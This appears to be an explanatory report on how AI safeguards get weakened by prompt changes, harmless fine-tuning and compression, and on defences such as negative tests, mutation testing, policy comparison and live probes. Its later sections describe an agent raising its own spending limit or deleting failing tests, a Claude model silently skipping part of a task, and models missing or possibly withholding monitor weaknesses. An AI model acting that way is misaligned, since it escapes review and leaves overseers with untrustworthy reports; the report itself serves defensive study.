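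xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a prompt to see which ones matter. It blamed three lines. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". A reviewer might have questioned the first line, but the other two look harmless. In a thread of extremist posts, however, matching the tone meant writing another one. xAI concluded, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, that the lines had led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances".

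*xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) reports that xAI stressed the update was independent of the language model. Tests of the model alone would therefore have given the same results before and after the update, even though the bot that people used had lost some of the restraint it learned in training.

The old instructions may not have been the whole cause. Engadget reported that the bot sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting, which is hard to explain if it was only echoing other people's posts. The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified", according to Ha. PolitiFact notes that xAI had also deliberately changed Grok's public prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The accident may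 have worsened the effects of this deliberate loosening, but outsiders can't rerun the bot with only one of the two changes to check.

xAI deleted the old code, rewrote the system around it and said it would publish the new prompt. Publication helps only if the published file contains everything that the model receives. If other code adds lines while the bot is running, a reviewer who reads the file will not see them.

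### A prompt line that passed weeks of tests

The Claude Code fault of April 2026 concerned quality rather than safety, but it shows how a harmful prompt change can pass careful testing. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the edit instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more.

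To make a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy, Anthropic added a line to a tool's prompt limiting how much the model wrote. It tested the line internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. After users complained about the tool, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed that the line lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic had already observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so the limit probably cut text that the model was using to work out its answers. Anthropic did not publish how many tasks the evaluation had, so outsiders can't judge how much of the 3% could be chance.

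One of the other two changes behind the complaints, which Anthropic released on 26 March, introduced a bug that made the model seem forgetful. The change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. It had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

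Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public. It also plans longer trial periods for changes that might make the model less capable, and will limit prompt lines written for one model to that model.

### Harmless training data that weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the same effect in two open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, after training on maths problems, sentiment classification and code.

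Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little training it takes to remove a safeguard. They fine-tuned two newer open models on ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. The table gives the share of replies judged unsafe. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources and restricts how far training can change the model.

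| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

A good safety score before fine-tuning did not predict the score afterwards. Some copies of the models received extra safety training, which reduced their unsafe replies to zero. One Llama copy that had received 256 safety examples gave unsafe replies to 85.7% of the harmful requests after it was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples.

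General tests might not have revealed the loss. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 74% to 70%. A team that looked only at this score might accept the drop in exchange for better performance on its own task. Llama's score fell further, from 69% to 55%, which would be harder to ignore.

Choosing the training data carefully helped only partly. Guo and colleagues used one method to pick the 100 examples least likely to interfere with safety. The standard Llama model trained on them still gave unsafe replies to 52.7% of the requests, compared with 76.2% for a random selection. A reviewer could have read every example, correctly found nothing wrong, and still approved a model that had lost most of its refusals.

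The damage was easy to repair because fine-tuning had not erased the models' ability to recognise harmful requests. When the researchers copied the internal state of the final layer from the intact Llama model into the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned model recovered 97% of its original preference for refusing. After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe replies back to zero. A team that knows its model has lost refusals can therefore restore them with little extra training.

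These results come from fairly small open models trained on data with no safety examples. A developer that mixes safety examples into every round of training would probably lose much less, and the 75% is not an estimate for the largest commercial models. But companies that adapt an open model for their own use may well train it without safety examples. Using LoRA doesn't reliably prevent this loss either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B, though less than harmful data did.

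### Making a model smaller

Companies also compress models to run them more cheaply. One method, quantization, stores the model's numbers with less precision. Customers might not consider the result a new model, and an engineer could reasonably record the change as a cost saving.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six open models with less compressed or uncompressed baselines. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers fell by less than two percentage points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop in refusals was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score rose by about 8 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common ways of storing each number in four bits. None of the 16 versions that kept five bits or more per number showed this pattern.

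Kadadekar worked alone, tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and relied on AI models to label the answers. A second AI judge agreed with the first on about 90% of the answers it checked, and all nine cases remained after its check. However, *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals instead.

Pruning, which removes parts of a model, can do similar damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), small models from several families refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% afterwards. Researchers then retrained the pruned models to recover their abilities. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and one kind of retraining, which used no safety data, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A team that measured only refusals of harmless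 prompts would have reported a large improvement and missed the drop in refusals of unsafe ones.

### How many prompts it takes to notice a small loss

Large losses are easy to detect if someone tests for them. Based on the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, a test of 20 harmful prompts would have produced about one unsafe reply before full fine-tuning and 15 afterwards. Small losses are much harder to detect but can matter a great deal for a model with many users.

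Suppose the old version of a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and the new one refuses 98%. The failure rate has doubled, from 1% to 2%. If people send the model 100,000 harmful requests a month, the new version answers 2,000 of them instead of 1,000.

With 200 test prompts, the developer should expect about two failures from the old version and four from the new one. A difference that small often arises by chance. In about 27% of such comparisons, the new version would fail no more often than the old one. If the old version failed twice, the new one would have to fail nine or ten times, depending on the statistical test, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. At that level, fewer than one in 20 comparisons of equally good versions would show a difference that large.

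The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a loss of this size. With failure rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per version. The table shows results for other losses.

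| Refusals before | Refusals after | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | About 100 |
| 99% | 95% | About 280 |
| 99% | 97% | About 770 |
| 99% | 98% | About 2,300 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | About 23,500 |

The better a safeguard is, the more prompts it takes to detect that its failure rate has doubled. Running the same prompts on both versions can reduce the number needed. If the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on, and on some others, about 800 prompts are enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 99% to 98%. The reduction is smaller in practice, because a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

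Adding test prompts helps only if they resemble the requests on which the safeguard may have weakened. A developer could run 23,500 plainly worded requests and learn little about a safeguard that now fails only on disguised ones.

### What "no regression was found" is worth

Many release rules allow a change if tests find no regression. If the tests are small, they will miss most regressions. With 200 prompts, a doubling of failures from 1% to 2% would produce a statistically significant result at most about 11% of the time, so the rule would approve the weaker version roughly nine times in ten. The rule also gives a team a reason to test less, since a smaller test is less likely to find a regression.

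A better rule would require the team to show that any loss is smaller than a stated limit. Suppose the limit is an increase of one percentage point in the failure rate. If both versions really fail 1% of the time, the team needs roughly 1,200 prompts per version for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a version exactly at the limit. A test with 200 prompts would usually be inconclusive, and under this rule the team could not release the change after an inconclusive test. The person responsible for the safeguard should set the limit before anyone sees the results, as with a device maker's predetermined plan.

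Testing a larger sample costs more, and an urgent fix may not be able to wait for it. The team can still report how large a drop its test could detect. For example, an approver learns much more from "We found no regression, and would probably have found a fall from 99% to 95%, but not one to 98%" than from "We found no regression". The report should also list the behaviours that the team tested. A larger sample would not have helped with the GPT-4o update, because no release test measured sycophancy.

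Testing more behaviours produces more false alarms. If a developer checks 40 behaviours at the 5% level and the tests are independent, an unchanged model will produce two false alarms on average, and at least one in 87% of releases. Reviewers who see false alarms in most releases may start to dismiss real alarms. The developer can reduce this risk by using new prompts to repeat each test that raised an alarm. About one false alarm in 20 would remain, but the second test must also be large enough to detect a real loss.

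## Which checks would detect a weakened safeguard?

Developers can only test a model's judgement on samples of prompts. Many other safeguards are code, written rules or settings, which developers can check more exactly. Every method misses some problems, so a company needs several.

### Negative tests for every path

A safeguard needs at least one negative test, which checks that an action is refused, for every path to the action it restricts. A refusal on one path doesn't show that the others are blocked. The purchasing agent, for example, might be able to buy something through its ordering tool, a supplier's website, a nightly restocking job or a second agent that it starts. A single negative test of the new batch path would have revealed the approval check lost when the delete function was refactored.

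The test should check the reply and also confirm that no order reached the supplier, because a program can log a refusal and place the order anyway. Another test should cut off the approval service to see whether the safeguard fails closed, meaning that it blocks the order when it can't get approval. Each negative test also needs a matching test that a permitted order goes through, since a system that refuses everything would pass all the negative ones.

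Testing every access rule once is not enough to find a weakened one. *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML* (Xu, Shrestha and Shen, 2018) compared ways of choosing tests for rules written in XACML, a standard language for access rules. Tests that only covered every rule were "far from adequate" for revealing most defects. The most effective tests showed that each condition in a rule can change the decision on its own.

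Testing the delete function this way takes four tests instead of eight. In the first, an agent tries to delete 500 rows without approval and should be refused. The other three each change one fact (a human user, 50 rows, a valid approval) and should succeed. If a refusal depended on ten conditions holding at once, 11 tests would be enough, instead of 1,024.

These tests run quickly. Most of the work is in listing the paths and keeping the list current, and the method fails when somebody adds a path without telling whoever writes the tests. A company can shorten the list by sending every deletion through one function and rejecting any other code that calls the database's delete command directly.

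### Mutation testing

Developers often judge tests by coverage, but a test can run a check without noticing whether it works. Mutation testing measures this by damaging the code on purpose:

1. Run the tests on the original code and confirm that they all pass.
2. Make a copy of the code with one small fault, such as "greater than" changed to "less than".
3. Run the tests on the copy. If any test fails, the tests have detected the fault. If they all pass, the fault has survived.
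4. Repeat with other faults, one at a time.
5. Set aside the edits that made no difference to what the code does.
6. Write a new test for each remaining fault that survived.

The score is

faults detected ÷ (faults inserted − faults that change nothing)

One version of the purchasing agent's check refuses orders above $100 without a manager's approval. It also refuses any order that would take the day's spending above $2,000. All amounts are in whole dollars.

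```
check_order(amount, spent_today, approval):
    if amount > 100 and approval is missing:
        refuse
    if spent_today + amount > 2000:
        refuse
    allow
```

Together, three tests run every line. An order for $50 at the start of the day should go through, one for $500 should not, and one for $50 after $1,990 of spending should not. None of these orders has a manager's approval. The table shows how well these tests detect ten faults.

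| Inserted fault | Detected? |
|---|---|
| The first "refuse" becomes "allow" | Yes |
| The second "refuse" becomes "allow" | Yes |
| The final "allow" becomes "refuse" | Yes |
| "amount > 100" becomes "amount < 100" | Yes |
| "and approval is missing" becomes "or approval is missing" | Yes |
| "> 2000" becomes "< 2000" | Yes |
| The $100 limit becomes $400 | No |
| Approved orders skip the daily limit | No |
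| An order for exactly $100 needs approval | No |
| Orders above $100 are refused even with approval | No |

Test coverage is 100%, but the tests detect only 6 of the 10 faulty edits. Changing "amount > 100" to "amount ≥ 101" would not count as an eleventh, because the two conditions are equivalent for whole-dollar amounts. Two of the four undetected faults let the agent spend more than it should. Four more tests would detect all the missed faults: $101 without approval, $100 without approval, $500 with approval, and $500 with approval after $1,900 of spending.

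Mutation testing isn't much use for detecting a lost safeguard unless it is done before the refactor, because nobody can damage a line that is already gone. Running it afterwards can even hide the loss. In the refactored delete function, the approval check never receives a deletion large enough to refuse. If nothing else calls the check, deleting it changes nothing, so step 5 would discard the one result that reveals the problem. Someone should find out why whenever an edit to a safeguard makes no difference.

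The main drawback of mutation testing is the computing time and developer attention it takes. Google runs 500 million tests a day, so its system inserts faults only in changed lines that tests already run. It adds at most one fault per line and shows developers no more than seven per file. Even so, developers at first called only 15% of the reported faults productive, according to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021). Six years of their feedback raised that share to 89%.

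Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied almost 15 million of these faults. Developers who saw more of them wrote more tests, and later changes to the same files left fewer faults undetected. The researchers also examined serious bugs that Google had already fixed, and found that mutation testing would probably have revealed the missing test before the bug went live. Projects chose whether to take part, so some of the improvement may have come from having more motivated teams.

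Google's system skips logging statements because developers rarely care about faults in them. That setting would be a mistake for AI safeguards, because a missing log entry is the failure that matters for a monitor or an audit trail.

### Meta's tests for privacy protections

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a tool Meta has used to insert particular kinds of fault into code. An engineer describes a concern, such as an earlier privacy bug, and an AI model inserts a similar bug into other code. In two further prompts, a model is asked to judge whether the edit changes the code's behaviour, and then to write a test that should pass on the original and fail on the damaged copy.

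Between October and December 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) in its Android apps and devices. ACH produced 9,095 altered versions that ran and passed every existing test. It classified 4,660 of them as real faults and generated 571 new tests, each of which caught a fault that every existing test missed. Almost half of the new tests (277) ran no additional lines of code, so a company that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded them.

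Engineers working on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They judged 36% of the tests they rated to be definitely or possibly relevant to privacy. Messenger engineers accepted 90% and WhatsApp engineers 56%, although the WhatsApp engineers rated the tests at least as relevant. Foster and colleagues suspect that team culture explains the gap. The acceptance rate is therefore better evidence of what engineers find useful than of how many privacy failures the tests will prevent.

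The model also produced some altered versions that contained no fault. In 93 of the 381 that researchers examined by hand, it had only added a comment, in one case describing a bug that it had not inserted. Removing comments beforehand raised the share of harmless edits that ACH recognised from 47% to 96%. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) says the company was extending the tool beyond privacy and to more programming languages.

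ACH's tests assume the current code is correct and guard against future changes. A follow-up paper, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes tests generated for a specific change as an engineer submits it. These tests pass on the old code and fail on the new, so each failure marks a difference in behaviour that may or may not be intended.

The more successful of their two methods had a model infer what the change was for and what could go wrong. It found at least one such difference in 7.9% of the changes it tested. Other models and fixed rules then filtered out likely false alarms, which cut the work for human reviewers by about 70%. The team generated 22,126 tests, including those from simpler methods used for comparison, and asked engineers about 41 differences. Eight were bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures.

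The team found one real bug for every five questions it put to engineers. That rate is acceptable because the team asked only whether a described change in behaviour was expected, and engineers could dismiss a false alarm within minutes. The study doesn't show how many bugs the tests missed.

Two of the fixed rules are particularly well suited to detecting weakened safeguards. One flags any change in behaviour when the engineer meant only to refactor, and the other flags unexpected changes in what a user's role permits. Both would flag a refactor that let an agent delete 500 rows without approval.

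### Proving that a new policy allows nothing extra

Permissions are often written as explicit rules, and mutation testing works on those too. In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, Martin and Xie inserted faults into the rules themselves. Software can also compare two sets of rules directly and cover every possible request, including ones nobody thought to test.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a tool for this called Zelkova, which translates each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A program called a solver then looks for a request that makes the new formula true and the old one false. If it proves that no such request exists, the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues report in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using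 SMT* that Zelkova answers 99% of such questions in under 160 milliseconds.

Cedar, a newer AWS language for writing permissions, has a similar analyser. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example with two rules for a shop's AI agent. The agent may refund less than $500, and it may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 units unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then edits the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. The discount rule changes as follows:

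- Old: quantity ≥ 50 and not limited-edition
- New: quantity ≥ 50 and not (limited-edition and quantity > 200)

The new rule allows any limited-edition order from 50 to 200 units, which the old rule refused, even though the edit adds a condition and so looks stricter. The solver can find one such order, of 73 units. It cannot find an order that the old rule allowed and the new one refuses, because none exists. The analyser therefore reports that discounts have become more permissive and refunds are equivalent. A negative test with 250 limited-edition units would have passed both before and after the edit.

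Comparing two policies gives one of four verdicts: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, which means each policy allows something the other refuses. A company could use these verdicts to decide automatically which permission changes loosen the policy and need strict review. Incomparable changes should also get strict review.

A refactor should not change what the rules permit, so a comparison of the old and new versions should always show that they are equivalent. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one rule of a photo-sharing app into three that seem to mean the same thing. The analyser reports that the new version is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

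Companies can run such a comparison on every proposed change. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* shows an edit that removes a condition allowing people to start and stop only their own machines. The edit fails the comparison, and a developer can have the result posted where reviewers will see it. Companies can compare the new policy with the previous version or with a fixed maximum. A fixed maximum limits how far small increases in access can add up, but it doesn't flag increases below that level.

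AWS charges for each check, and the tool fails a policy if it cannot determine whether the policy grants new access. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes a more important limit, which is that the tool examines only the policies, not their environment. If a rule lets "staff" use a tool and someone adds 1,000 contractors to the staff group, the comparison won't detect the new access because the rule hasn't changed.

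Since March 2026, AWS has let customers apply Cedar rules to AI agents through a gateway that checks each request to use a tool, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The rules have no effect when an agent reaches a tool without going through the gateway. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, which makes it a poor fit for rules about the order of an agent's actions, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out. To enforce "send no email after opening a customer's file", it would need another program to supply the history, and that program would need its own tests.

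Formal comparison works for explicit rules but not for a model's judgement, because nobody can write a formula for what a classifier should count as a dangerous request. A solver could prove that an agent still needs the classifier's verdict before it acts, but it could not prove that the verdict is correct.

### Probes in live operation

All the checks so far run before release, but the live system may differ from the one that passed them. For example, AWS offers a mode that evaluates Cedar rules and logs the decisions without enforcing them. This mode is useful for trying out a policy, but if someone leaves it on, even correct rules will block nothing.

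A live probe would reveal a weakened safeguard. The probe is a harmless request that the safeguard should block, sent on a schedule to the system people actually use. The purchasing agent could try to order a $5,000 chair from a dummy supplier that never ships anything. A probe of a biology filter could ask for help making an invented germ more infectious. If the probe gets through, it does no harm, and someone receives an alarm.

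Every route needs its own probe, including the routes that employees, contractors and suppliers use. A daily probe from a contractor's account would probably have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biology filters within a day instead of eleven months. Each probe has to carry the same labels as other traffic on its route, because a probe labelled "test" shows only how the system treats tests. The list of routes should come from billing or network records, because the team that runs a safeguard may not know about traffic that never reaches it.

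Probes, which are test requests that a safeguard should block, are good at detecting one that is switched off but often miss one that is slightly worse. If a filter begins to miss 10% of these requests, hourly probes have a 92% chance of detecting the problem within a day. If it misses one in 1,000, the chance is about 2%. Probes should also be requests that a working filter blocks almost every time. If it normally missed 1% of them, hourly probes would raise a false alarm about one day in five.

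Running 20 routes at that rate takes only 480 requests a day. Staff spend more time keeping the dummy accounts working and the probes out of business statistics. They also need to vary the probes' wording, because if the same few probes end up in a classifier's training data, the classifier may learn to block them and little else.

### Counting the checks that should have run

If the program that sends those 480 probes loses access to the suppliers' route, it will send only 456, through the other 19 routes. If the safeguards block all 456, a report that divides blocked probes by results received will show 100%, and would still do so if 18 more routes dropped out. Dividing by the 480 probes that should have run gives 95%, and a breakdown by route shows that the suppliers' route has no results.

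A missing result should count as a failure until someone explains it. The list of expected checks has to be separate from the program that runs them, or a check that disappears from the program will also disappear from the list.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) found this fault in practice. It studied a healthcare company's software for scheduling, payroll and notes, which AI agents had written for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She could not realistically review the code herself, so she relied on tests, monitors and other agents. The researchers interviewed her twice and went through six months of project records.

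One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. An audit had stopped running without raising a failure. Several backup monitors checked only that steps in the backup process had taken place, not that a usable backup existed. Someone has to restore a file from the backup and open it to establish that.

In the most disruptive incident, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it. A company that connects probes to an automatic response should consider what the response will do when a probe gives a wrong result, since alerting a person is safer than repeatedly restarting a system.

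The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." When she found a bug, she had the failure recreated to confirm that the new test would detect it. This is mutation testing with a few hand-picked faults. It takes far less work than inserting thousands, but it covers only failures that someone has already seen or imagined.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside references that she had not used to build them: three lists of common security weaknesses and the US rules on protecting health data. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82.1%). That is a respectable result for checks that grew mostly out of past mistakes, but an item counted as covered if a relevant check existed, even if that check could miss some faults of that kind. The agents may also have learned these public lists in training.

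This is a single case with one operator and one platform. The operator built both the software and its checks, which may have made her account too favourable. Nobody repeated the project without the checks to see whether it would have had more defects. The reviewing agents belonged to the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. The case shows that these failures occur, but not how common they are.

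### Who may edit the tests

Suppose an engineer raises the purchasing agent's limit from $100 to $1,000. The negative test, which checks that a $101 order is refused, now fails, so the engineer changes the test amount to $1,001 in the same edit and every test passes again. This is ordinary maintenance if the head of finance approved the new limit, but the tests can't show whether anyone approved it, because they show only that the code and the tests agree.

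A company can prevent this by giving a safeguard and its tests different owners. Anyone who changes the safeguard must first run the old tests on the new code. If a test fails, the test owner decides whether it is out of date. Any edit to the test goes through a separate review, before the change to the safeguard is reviewed. An edit that makes a negative test easier to pass counts as loosening.

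The same protection should cover everything else that decides whether a test passes. This includes the pass mark, the list of tests to skip, any stand-in for a real approval, the maximum policy used in formal comparisons and the list of expected probes. Changing any of these can turn a failure into a pass even if the test itself stays the same.

*AutoCedar* (2026) applies this principle to permissions that an AI model writes. The system uses material that people have reviewed to work out what the policy must allow and refuse, and fixes these requirements before the model starts. The model can then revise its policy any number of times, but cannot change the requirements to fit it.

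Separate ownership slows legitimate changes, because they need two reviews instead of one. The delay is smaller if the tests use the system from outside, as a user or an agent would. For example, a test that asks to delete 500 rows and checks whether they are still there will work however an engineer rearranges the code. If a test calls an internal function by name instead, it will break when someone renames the function, and the test's owner will get used to approving edits. A refactor should not require changes to tests that use the system from outside, so a refactor that also edits a negative test deserves a closer look.

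The owner can also check an edited test by inserting the faults that the old version detected. If the new version misses any of them, the edit has weakened the test, even if it looked like tidying up.

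## What changes when an AI system writes or reviews changes to its own safeguards?

An independent check is useful only if the author of a change can't also rewrite the check. This is getting harder to arrange because AI models now write most of the new code at the leading AI companies, presumably including code that limits and monitors those same models.

### How much of the code people still read

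Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that agents wrote about 50% of its code, The Stack reported. By October, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all reporting that AI wrote 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The companies reported these figures themselves and may not all have measured the same thing.

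*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI-written code affected human review at a mid-sized business-software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

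| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, which means the number without review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

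He and colleagues urge caution about the size of the effect. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, and the gain was about 1.46 times in a stricter comparison with coworkers in the same months. The company also placed no limit on spending on AI tools, so other companies would probably gain less. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the value of the extra code.

Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-authored changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss many defects. For example, nobody would have a reason to reverse a change that removed an approval check.

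Open-source projects also merge a lot of AI-assisted code without outside review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although a project would normally want to check those developers' changes more carefully.

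### An agent that can edit its own limits

Suppose the purchasing agent has to order a $400 printer today, but the manager who approves purchases is away. If the agent can edit the file that contains its $100 limit, it can finish the task quickly by raising the limit. It would then have exempted itself from review, even if its only aim was to buy the printer. Similarly, if someone tells an agent to make all the tests pass, deleting a failing negative test would satisfy the instruction just as repairing the safeguard would.

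Employees who screen their own changes also have a conflict of interest, but a company can deter them from skipping review with a penalty that takes up more of their team's time than skipping saved. This penalty wouldn't deter an AI agent, which has no working time to lose, so the company has to stop the agent from screening its own changes or check the results of its screening.

An agent can also weaken a safeguard by doing less than it was asked to do. thezvi describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but would not invent new ones, and Anthropic discovered this only three days later, when someone went through the notebook by hand. He has some sympathy with the refusal because the request was for something dangerous, but he thinks Claude should have refused openly. An agent that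 silently skips part of a job could leave a safeguard with incomplete tests that look complete.

Coding tools generally deal with these risks by restricting some actions and edits to some files. The agent can take some actions freely, needs a person's approval for others, and is barred from a few. Edits to its own permissions belong in one of the last two groups. Many tools also let a company set central rules that neither the agent nor the employee using it can change. On code-hosting services such as GitHub, a project can name the people responsible for particular files and block edits to those files from being merged until one of them approves.

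These protections depend on someone listing the right files. A company might protect the permission settings but forget the plain-language instructions that the agent reads at the start of every task. The approval check in the delete function was in ordinary code that engineers had good reason to edit.

Approval requests also lose their value if an agent makes so many that people accept them out of habit, or if a forgotten setting turns them off, as happened at Anthropic.

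### Would an AI reviewer notice?

AI reviewers are fast, don't get tired and can read everything. Claude searched 133 million contractor exchanges for Anthropic, which would have taken a person more than 1,000 working years at one minute each. A reviewer based on Claude Opus 4.8 also checks Anthropic's pull requests, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of these reviews.

The main concern is that the author and the reviewer may be the same model. If a model didn't recognise a fault while writing the code, it may not recognise it when reading the code either. The same problem arises when a company adds a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one missed. If each reviewer misses a share m of the faults, the share that both miss is

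m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' misses. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The table assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of faults.

| Correlation (ρ) | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 120 |
| 1 | 200 |

If two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many faults get through as when their errors are independent. The second reviewer catches nothing the first missed if the correlation is 1.

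Using a different model for the review should help, but different models can make the same omission. In Li and colleagues' study, every model left out a protection that the requirements didn't mention, though nearly all of them could name it when asked. The same model might therefore catch its own omission when reviewing the change if it is asked the right question. "List every way an agent could delete rows without approval" is probably a better instruction than "Check this change for problems."

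Anthropic's internal monitoring gives some idea of what AI reviewers miss. Models read a sample of what the company's agents do and flag behavior such as attempts to weaken security or make agents harder to observe. A second stage filters these flags, and staff read about 50 of the most concerning cases a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

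Anthropic also asked several of its models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, and they didn't mention simple ones the company already knew about. A company that relied on these models to review its monitoring would have missed those weaknesses. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model can't deliberately exploit a weakness it doesn't know about. However, a model that knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet would have given the same answer. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic, though less severe.

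### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, the company's account of its own safety. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and the model opened it by disclosing its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models."

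Claude called the draft candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms, according to The Next Web:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- The draft relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, although that mechanism had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended. Claude argued that the company could have published a general description.

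The risk report itself describes a failure like the one in the second criticism. Anthropic had tried to keep transcripts from an experiment on deceptive behaviour out of its training data. The filters were misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several model generations, thezvi reports.

Claude also disclosed that Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". The review is good evidence that a model with wide access can produce criticism that embarrasses its developer. Claude could read Anthropic's Slack messages, while OpenAI's outside assessors can't read OpenAI's.

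It is weaker evidence that such a review is independent, because Anthropic chose the reviewer, set its task and decided what to do with the answer. The company called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway.

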